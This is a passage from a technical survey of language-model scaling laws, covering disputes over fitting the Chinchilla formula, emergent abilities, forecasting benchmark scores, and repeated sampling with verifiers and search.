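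Another error arises when the model sizes tested are not centred on the best size, which nobody knows in advance. If most are too small or most are too large, the minimum of the fitted parabola shifts towards the middle of the sizes tested. If the tests are further off centre at larger compute budgets, the estimated growth exponent is also wrong, and the error increases the further the formula is extrapolated.

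Czech and colleagues measured the effect on data that they read off a graph in Meta's Llama 3 paper. They extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model. The parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did. If the direct fit is right, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Unequal exponents can't be the main cause of the gap, because α and β were within about 3% of each other. The two methods nearly agreed once the team removed off-centre points and budgets at which the loss curve was too flat to show a clear minimum.

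### Other formulas, and other fits of the same formula

Because the Chinchilla formula simply adds its two penalties, it implies that an extra billion parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text the model has seen. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on the Farseer collection of about 400 training runs and found that extra parameters helped more when there was more text. They propose a formula with one more exponent:

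L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer runs and on 134 runs that the team trained at Meta. For three models larger than any in the Meta runs, this formula's average error in predicted loss was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. The improvement was much smaller for the largest Farseer models, where the errors were 2.3% and 2.5%. On the original Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well.

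The extra exponent does not change the rule for splitting a budget, because the split that minimizes the sum in brackets also minimizes its k-th power. The best model size still grows as C^(β/(α+β)). But the fitted values of A, B, α and β are different, so the recommended split is too. The best number of tokens per parameter falls by about 22% with each tenfold increase in compute on the Farseer runs, and rises by nearly 20% on the Meta runs. At ten times the compute of the largest Farseer runs, the new and old formulas give tokens-per-parameter ratios that differ by a factor of about ten.

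Even a single formula can fit the same data with different parameter values. A high floor with a fast decline can look almost the same as a low floor with a slow decline over the measured range. The following table compares two fits of the Chinchilla formula to the Chinchilla runs. The first is the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Czech and colleagues made the second while checking their software. The predictions assume the best split of each budget.

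| | Besiroglu and colleagues | Czech and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.905 |
| Size exponent α | 0.348 | 0.351 |
| Data exponent β | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| Loss at 10²¹ FLOP | 2.306 | 2.312 |
| Tokens per parameter at 10²¹ FLOP | 22 | 14 |
| Loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.880 | 1.946 |
| Tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 | 3 |

The two fits predict almost the same loss at 10²¹ FLOP, near the top of the experimental range. But reaching a loss of 1.946 takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to the first fit and 57 times as much according to the second. The two teams used slightly different selections of runs and measured the error differently. The second fit also closely matches one that Besiroglu and colleagues got when they put back five outliers, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. A few unusual runs may therefore explain much of the difference.

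Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four sets of real training runs in the usual way, then searched systematically for other coefficients that fitted the same runs at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in the runs, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed in the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

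Part of this spread comes from imperfect fitting. The usual procedure tries about 3,000 starting points and keeps the best result. On these datasets, that result had an error 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Better fitting would narrow the range but might not eliminate it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error that differed by a factor of 75. These factors compare the most extreme fits, so two typical fits would differ less.

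A fit can't separate the effects of model size and data if all its training runs have the same number of tokens per parameter, because size and data then grow in proportion. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that such fits make poor predictions at other ratios.

### What holds across datasets

The growth exponents vary less than these disagreements might suggest.

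| Training runs and method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, Porian and colleagues | 0.50 |
| OpenWebText2, Porian and colleagues | 0.52 |
| OpenWebText2, DeepSeek | 0.58 |
| Llama 3, parabolas | 0.46 |
| Chinchilla, Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 |
| Chinchilla, Czech and colleagues | 0.57 |
| Farseer, formula with k | 0.55 |
| Meta's 134 runs, formula with k | 0.46 |

For all the exponents in the table, growing model size and data at about the same rate is a fair approximation. With 10,000 times the compute, the lowest exponent gives a model about 70 times as large and the highest gives one about 210 times as large, while the 2020 exponent of 0.73 gives one about 830 times as large.

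The ratio is much less certain. If it starts at 20 tokens per parameter, a 10,000-fold increase in compute raises it to 42 under one of the same two exponents and lowers it to less than 5 under the other. Researchers also disagree about why the estimates differ. DeepSeek attributed its high exponent on OpenWebText2 to the quality of the text, but Porian and colleagues got a lower one on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data. The MiniCPM paper, which introduced a family of small models, reported a best ratio well above Chinchilla's and credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got a result close to Chinchilla's.

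As with the uneven splits in the previous section, a wrong ratio does not waste much compute. Training at 20 tokens per parameter wastes about a sixth of the compute if the best ratio is just under 5, and about a twentieth if it is 42. An error in the predicted loss can waste far more, because a developer may pay for a huge training run and get a much smaller improvement than the formula predicted.

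## From loss to scores on tasks

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on the MMLU exam questions. Loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, most of which has nothing to do with exams. A test score depends on the few tokens that make an answer right or wrong, and on how the test is scored. The same steady fall in loss can therefore leave one test score flat while another rises gradually or jumps.

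### Why a score can jump

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power. An accuracy of 80% per step gives an 11% chance, and 95% gives 60%. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, this chance also equals e^(−10 × loss per step).

| Loss per step | Accuracy per step | All ten steps right |
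|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

On a test of single steps, these models would improve gradually. On a test of 100 ten-step problems, the first model would usually score zero, and so would any model worse than it. Someone who tested only those models on the ten-step problems would see no progress, even though the loss was falling.

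Scores on multiple-choice tests also have a flat stretch. With four options, a model that can't tell which is correct scores about 25%, even as its general command of language improves. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which spreads the rise in scores over a wider range of losses.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes and then did much better. Here are some of them, with the scale at which the ability appeared:

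| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, fine-tuned to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from written reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

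The last case shows why forecasters worried. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on this test even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM then succeeded with a similar design at a larger scale. The thresholds can also change with training. A 40-million-parameter model could add 8-digit numbers after fine-tuning, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower other thresholds too.

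In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. Their argument is the ten-step calculation above, applied to tokens. If the loss per token falls as a power law, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly, but the chance of getting a whole string right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

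"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether some abilities seem to emerge suddenly in larger models because of how answers are scored. It used four GPT-3 models on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The smaller models seemed unable to solve these problems when scored by exact match, but performance improved smoothly with size when scored by the number of wrong tokens in each answer. A larger set of test questions also showed that the small models were right slightly more often than chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the cases that others had labelled emergent used one of two all-or-nothing metrics, either exact match or full credit only for ranking the correct option first.

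This explains the arithmetic results well, but the jumps still matter because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They called the explanation incomplete because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where no answer can be partly correct, and because they could not predict from the falling loss at what model size the score would rise.

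Later experiments found jumps that remain under smoother metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), models stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2. On the exams, the probability of the correct option, a continuous metric, also began to rise at about that loss. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on their text with their tokenizer.

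Some of the remaining suddenness may be due to chance. Researchers usually train one model at each size, with one random seed (the number that sets the initial parameters and the order of the data). In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually. A researcher with one model per size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups still appeared when the team measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy.

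Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 500 million parameters, using 80 different random seeds and trained each copy further. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies learned to produce valid multiple-choice answers and others scored near zero. All 80 copies of a model three times as large scored around chance or better. These results show that seeds can matter in a language model, but the copies differed largely in whether they learned the answer format. The results don't establish how much of the jumps in large models is due to chance.

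Researchers also disagree about what the models acquire. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses Lu and colleagues' proposal that supposedly emergent abilities combine memory and knowledge of language with in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice question has only one step, so multiplying probabilities across steps cannot explain irregular scores on it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the irregularity to the probabilities that models give the incorrect options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4%, but also raises that of an incorrect option from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the correct option falls by 0.69, but its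 answer changes from right to wrong.

The team measured how closely results on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct option was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the team rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further. The Brier score is continuous and had smoothed out some jumps in the 2023 study, but it did not restore the correlation, so a metric that removes jumps does not necessarily make scores predictable.

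### Predicting accuracy in two steps

Developers who want to forecast a score often predict a loss first. They use the loss on the test's correct answers, which is more relevant than the loss on general text. One version, by Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, starts by fitting a formula of the Chinchilla type to this task loss, L. The second step converts L into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

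accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score at very high loss, usually close to chance, and b + a is the highest score the curve can reach. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. For example, a four-option test might have b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = 5 and L₀ = 1.

| Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 28% |
| 1.2 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 92% |

The loss falls by 0.4 from each row to the next, but accuracy rises by 16 points, then 32, then 16. An error of 0.05 in the first step's loss estimate changes the accuracy forecast by about 4 points at the midpoint of the curve and by less than 1 point at a loss of 0.4. If all the small models have losses above 1.6, their scores lie between 25% and 28%, and sigmoids with very different midpoints and ceilings fit them about equally well.

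Bhagia and colleagues fitted both steps to a "ladder" of small models that took about 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict. One of these had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores on these tasks often fluctuated more. Predicting accuracy from size and data in a single step was much less accurate.

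Meta used a similar method for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers related the loss on correct answers to training compute in small models, then fitted a sigmoid from loss to accuracy. They included older Llama 2 models in the second fit to add data at higher accuracies. Their forecast only slightly underestimated the largest model's accuracy on ARC Challenge.

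Researchers can sometimes predict accuracy directly from training compute, without predicting loss first. According to the literature review in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute when developers keep the training method the same.

### Fitting a law across existing models

Few researchers can afford to train their own series of models of increasing size. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 public models from 21 families. Compute alone predicts ability poorly across families, because better data or training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Three combined scores, S₁ to S₃, accounted for about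 97% of the variation across a set of common benchmarks, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. The first is roughly a general average, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

Two equations then connect compute to a new task:

Sᵢ = νᵢ + θᵢ ln C

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Each family has its own ν and θ, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. The second equation is a sigmoid written in linear form, and its coefficients are the same for every family.

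Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict the scores of stronger models. They tested this on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. With many more models plotted, the apparent jumps in score became steep but smooth sigmoids, and the fit to weaker models predicted where scores would rise. Forecasts from compute alone were much less accurate. The formulas, which the team published in May 2024, also worked for 20 models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B.

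That is good evidence that abilities on different tests rise together. But the second equation predicts one score from other scores, so to forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer must also know how efficient its family will be. Developers also increasingly train on material resembling the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites work showing that this makes scores look more predictable but mixes the effect of scale with the effect of a model's release date.

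### How often the forecasts fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly along a line that one could extrapolate. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse as loss improved, or stayed flat and then jumped. The count is strict, because a clean sigmoid would be classed as flat and then jumping. The usual straight-line method fails on these 28 tasks, but some of them might be predictable with a better curve.

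Other details of the set-up can change how scores relate to loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the team compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. The collection that seemed to give better scores at the same loss changed when they measured loss on computer code instead of web text. On CommonsenseQA, scores went both up and down as loss fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in model design, question format and the number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too small a range of losses.

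### Newer methods

Some newer methods include the prompt in the formula. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, model a score as a function of training compute C and prompt length n:

score = [1 − e^(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − e^(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

Each bracket rises towards 1 with diminishing returns. The penalty term sharply lowers the score when the prompt is longer than the model can handle. Because the brackets are multiplied together, a longer prompt cannot make up for a model that is too weak to use it. In the tests, the extra length came from as many as 511 solved examples.

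The team fitted the formula to twelve versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, then tried it on five other models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Errors are measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Average error, fitted models | Average error, other models | Largest error, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.069 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.260 |
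| Machine translation | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.059 |

The small errors in the first column mostly show that the formula describes the effect of prompt length well. The fitted models differed in training compute by only a factor of two, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size. The error of 0.260 was for Gemma-2-2B, which did far better on common-sense questions than the formula predicted from its compute.

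Most of these laws deal with tests where the model chooses from given options. For written answers, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the pass rate:

−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

The study tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on school maths problems. To predict the pass rate of the model with the most compute reliably, it needed results from models with at least about a hundredth of that compute. The error in −ln(pass rate) was then about 10% for single attempts. At a predicted pass rate of 5%, an error of that size would put the true rate between 3.7% and 6.7%. The values of E₀, C₀ and α also depend on how many attempts the model gets.

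The team also tried a law that uses the probability the model assigns to a correct written solution in place of compute. Its coefficients hardly changed when the team fitted it to models with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. However, its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and they still require knowing the probability that the target model assigns to the solutions.

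*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid-type laws.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Whether two models with the same loss get the same scores depends mainly on their training data. Du and colleagues kept the data, tokenizer and design the same, and found that a small model trained for longer did about as well on all twelve tests as a larger model with the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which this also held across different designs and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Under those conditions, the Chinchilla formula gives a reasonable first estimate of how much extra training makes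 up for fewer parameters, although scores on tests of factual knowledge and of reasoning can respond differently.

The estimate can fail badly when the training data differ. Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on C4 did better than models trained on RedPajama at choosing the right ending for a passage, even when the C4 models had worse loss on computer code. A small model trained on well-chosen text can therefore match a larger one on a test without matching its loss on general text, but it may not match the larger model on other tests.

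Benchmark scores near the maximum are a poor measure of what extra model size adds. Ruan and colleagues found that, under their usual compute limit, so many of the weaker models already scored near 100% on arithmetic that predicting the stronger models' scores was trivial. If one model gets 99% of single steps right and another gets 99.9%, they differ by less than one point on a test of single steps, but on tasks with 100 independent steps, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%.

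## Repeated attempts and search with a smaller model

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a small model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a larger model solves it 30% of the time but uses ten times as much compute per attempt. The small model can make ten attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one.

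| Attempts by the large model | Large model succeeds | Small model succeeds, with ten times the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 64% |
| 4 | 76% | 87% |

The small model does better at every budget because ten of its attempts all fail only 60% of the time, while a single attempt by the large model fails 70% of the time. But the calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard and that someone can recognise a right answer.

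### When some problems are much harder

Suppose the small model solves 5% of problems on average in a single attempt, but its chance of solving a problem is 10% for half of them and zero for the rest. Ten attempts then solve 65% of the first half and none of the second, or 33% overall, compared with 40% if the chance were 5% for every problem. A hundred attempts solve almost exactly half of all the problems, and further attempts can't raise the total above half.

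Real problem sets can be even more uneven. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B succeeded on an average of 27% of attempts per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems. That would give a pass@10 of 96% if all the problems were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding attempts by a different model may not help much, since Gemma 7B tended to fail on the same problems.

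### How far repeated sampling goes

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured pass@k on five sets of maths and programming problems. They generated 10,000 answers per problem with Llama 3 8B and 70B on four of the sets. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real software issues from GitHub, and they made 250 attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They also tested some smaller models.

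| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma 2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem. The Pythia result on MATH looks even more impressive, though some of those successes may be lucky guesses because only the final answer is graded. The Pythia models failed completely on programming contests, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of code in their training data. This failure shows that extra attempts can't replace missing skills.

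Within a model family, the curves of pass@k against the logarithm of k had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. A smaller model therefore needs a roughly constant multiple of the larger model's attempts to solve the same share of problems. It uses less compute overall if that multiple is smaller than the ratio of the larger model's compute per attempt to the smaller model's. With equal inference compute, Llama 3 8B always solved more problems than the 70B model on two sets of word problems and one of formal proofs, but the 70B model was almost always better on programming contests.

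Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. DeepSeek's model was cheaper, but it was not small. An issue counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer fixing a new bug may not have such tests.

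### Why pass rates follow power laws

Averaged over a set of problems, the pass rate often followed a simple formula:

−ln(pass rate) ≈ a/k^b

This is surprising, because the chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, every ten more attempts multiply the chance of failure by 0.35, so it eventually falls faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by how problems vary in difficulty. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the share still unsolved falls as 1/k^b.

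In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of problems unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts. A smaller b means more very hard problems, and with b = 0.3, halving the share unsolved takes ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in k appears only if the success rates have this kind of tail near zero. They found such tails for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, while the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as expected.

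Training can change the tail. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which b rises with the amount of training data, up to a limit set by the problems themselves. Levi recommends using compute for training until b is near this limit, and for repeated attempts after that. Experiments with image labels and school maths showed the same pattern, but it is uncertain how well the rule applies to the full training of a language model.

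Forecasting pass@k beyond the number of attempts made is risky. With 16 attempts, it is hard to tell whether a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts or once in 5,000. Yet the chance of solving it within 1,000 attempts is 86% in the first case and only 18% in the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that adding more problems does not generally remove this uncertainty. In Brown and colleagues' data for four combinations of model and dataset, with 16 attempts per problem, the range of possible failure rates at 1,000 attempts spanned a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. With 64 attempts, the range for both models on MATH shrank to about 3%.

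*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fitting a smooth distribution of success rates and making extra attempts at the hard problems. But a smooth distribution can miss a few unusual problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singh and Singh found that a forecast from such a distribution understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. Almost all those failures came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts.

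### Choosing one answer

A user who wants one answer needs a way to choose among the attempts, such as a *verifier*, which is a test, program or model that judges whether an answer is correct.

*Automatic checks.* A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so any increase in pass@k means more problems solved. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs against the expected ones, are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. In the programming contests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

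*Majority voting* picks the most common final answer. It needs no verifier, but it works only for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and not for essays. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the vote is almost certain to be wrong with enough attempts, even though pass@k approaches 100%. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that voting accuracy converges exponentially fast to the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most likely one.

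Voting can still be quick because the attempts can run at the same time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy on MATH problems up to 1.6 times faster by voting than by reasoning for longer.

A learned scoring model, usually called a reward model, can give each answer a score. *Best-of-N* takes the answer with the highest score. *Weighted voting* adds up the scores of all attempts that reached the same answer, so an answer can win by being common, by scoring well, or both. With more attempts, best-of-N is also more likely to find a wrong answer that the reward model rates very highly. Iyengar shows that best-of-N's success rate converges, as the number of attempts grows, to the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores.

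Voting and scoring both stopped helping early in Brown and colleagues' tests. When Llama 3 8B went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting, scoring or weighted voting rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

*Step-by-step search.* A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so a search can abandon bad attempts before they are finished. Beam search is the standard version. To run it with 16 candidates and a width of 4, the system

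1. generates 16 possible first steps and scores them,
2. keeps the best 4,
3. generates 4 next steps from each, which makes 16 again, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

Lookahead search also generates a few steps ahead before scoring each candidate, which makes the scores more accurate but uses more compute. Wu and colleagues' own method, REBASE, keeps more variety. It divides the next steps among candidates in proportion to e^(score/T), where the constant T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. If T = 0.2 and there are 16 steps to divide between two candidates scoring 0.9 and 0.5, the first gets 14 and the second 2.

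### A 7B model against a 34B model

Wu and colleagues asked which model size and which of these methods give the best accuracy for a fixed amount of inference compute. They first fine-tuned Pythia models of several sizes on maths problems and compared them on GSM8K with weighted voting. Small models were best at low budgets, but their accuracy levelled off as the budget grew, and larger models overtook them. In the fitted trend, the best model size grows about sevenfold when inference compute grows tenfold, which leaves enough compute for only about 1.4 times as many attempts.

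They then tested Llemma, a family of maths models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems. These results use weighted voting:

| Model and method | Solutions | FLOP per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, independent attempts | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| 34B, independent attempts | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

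With the REBASE search method, the 7B model matched the accuracy of the 34B model's independent attempts using an eighth of the compute. The 34B model still had the highest accuracy when it also used REBASE. Monte Carlo tree search, which comes from game-playing programs and runs many trial continuations, did worse than independent attempts at every compute budget because the trials used so much compute.

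When both models used the same method, the 7B model needed about half as much compute as the 34B model for similar accuracy. But a 34-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of both. The FLOP figures for independent attempts correspond to about 280 tokens per solution for either model, so they probably leave out the scoring. Scoring each solution once would take nearly five times as much compute as generating it with the 7B model. With scoring included, the 7B model would need roughly 1.5 times as much compute as the 34B model when both make independent attempts. A small model can therefore lose its compute advantage if it needs a large model to choose its answers.

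### Extra attempts against a model 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) also counted training compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH problems and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. On the two easiest groups of problems, more beam search lowered accuracy because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring model, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or only one or two steps long. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

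They also fine-tuned the model to revise its earlier answers. Revising one answer repeatedly worked slightly better than making the same number of separate attempts, but the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote was still needed to choose among the versions. Using the whole compute budget for revisions worked best on easy problems, while hard ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the best method for each difficulty level matched best-of-N with up to four times less compute, for example with 16 attempts instead of 64. This comparison excludes the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty.

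For the comparison with a larger model, suppose the larger one has M times as many parameters and trains on the same number of tokens. It then costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token to run. Let R be the number of tokens generated for users divided by the number of training tokens. Since training takes 6N FLOP per token and inference takes 2N, the small model can match the larger one's total compute by multiplying its own inference compute by

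M + 3(M − 1)/R

The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters, which gives these multiples for the three ratios that Snell and colleagues tested:

| Inference tokens per training token (R) | Small model's inference compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

When the developer expects little use, the compute saved by training a smaller model is enough for hundreds of attempts at each question. When use is heavy, that saving is spread over so many questions that the compute for extra attempts comes almost entirely from the 14-fold difference in inference compute.

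The larger model answered each problem once. On the easiest problems, the small model with extra inference compute was generally better, even under heavy use. On problems of medium difficulty, it was usually better when R was low. The larger model was often the better use of compute on the two hardest groups of problems, and more generally as R rose. On the very hardest problems, the small model gained little from any amount of extra inference compute.

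Part of the small model's success may come from the set-up. The larger model was trained on the same number of tokens, which is not the best way to spend a bigger training budget, and the small model's methods were chosen using difficulty levels based on the true answers. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported a result with a much bigger gap in size. A model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems when the smaller model used the best search method for the task. The best method again depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

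### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that it accepts any one attempt is s = p + f(1 − p). The chance of ending up with a right answer after k attempts is then

(p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

The term in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1. The factor p/s is the share of accepted answers that are right, and more attempts can't change it. For the small model with p = 0.05 on every problem:

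| Wrong answers accepted (f) | Right after 10 attempts | Right after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 84% |
| 5% | 33% | 51% |
| 10% | 27% | 34% |
| 20% | 19% | 21% |

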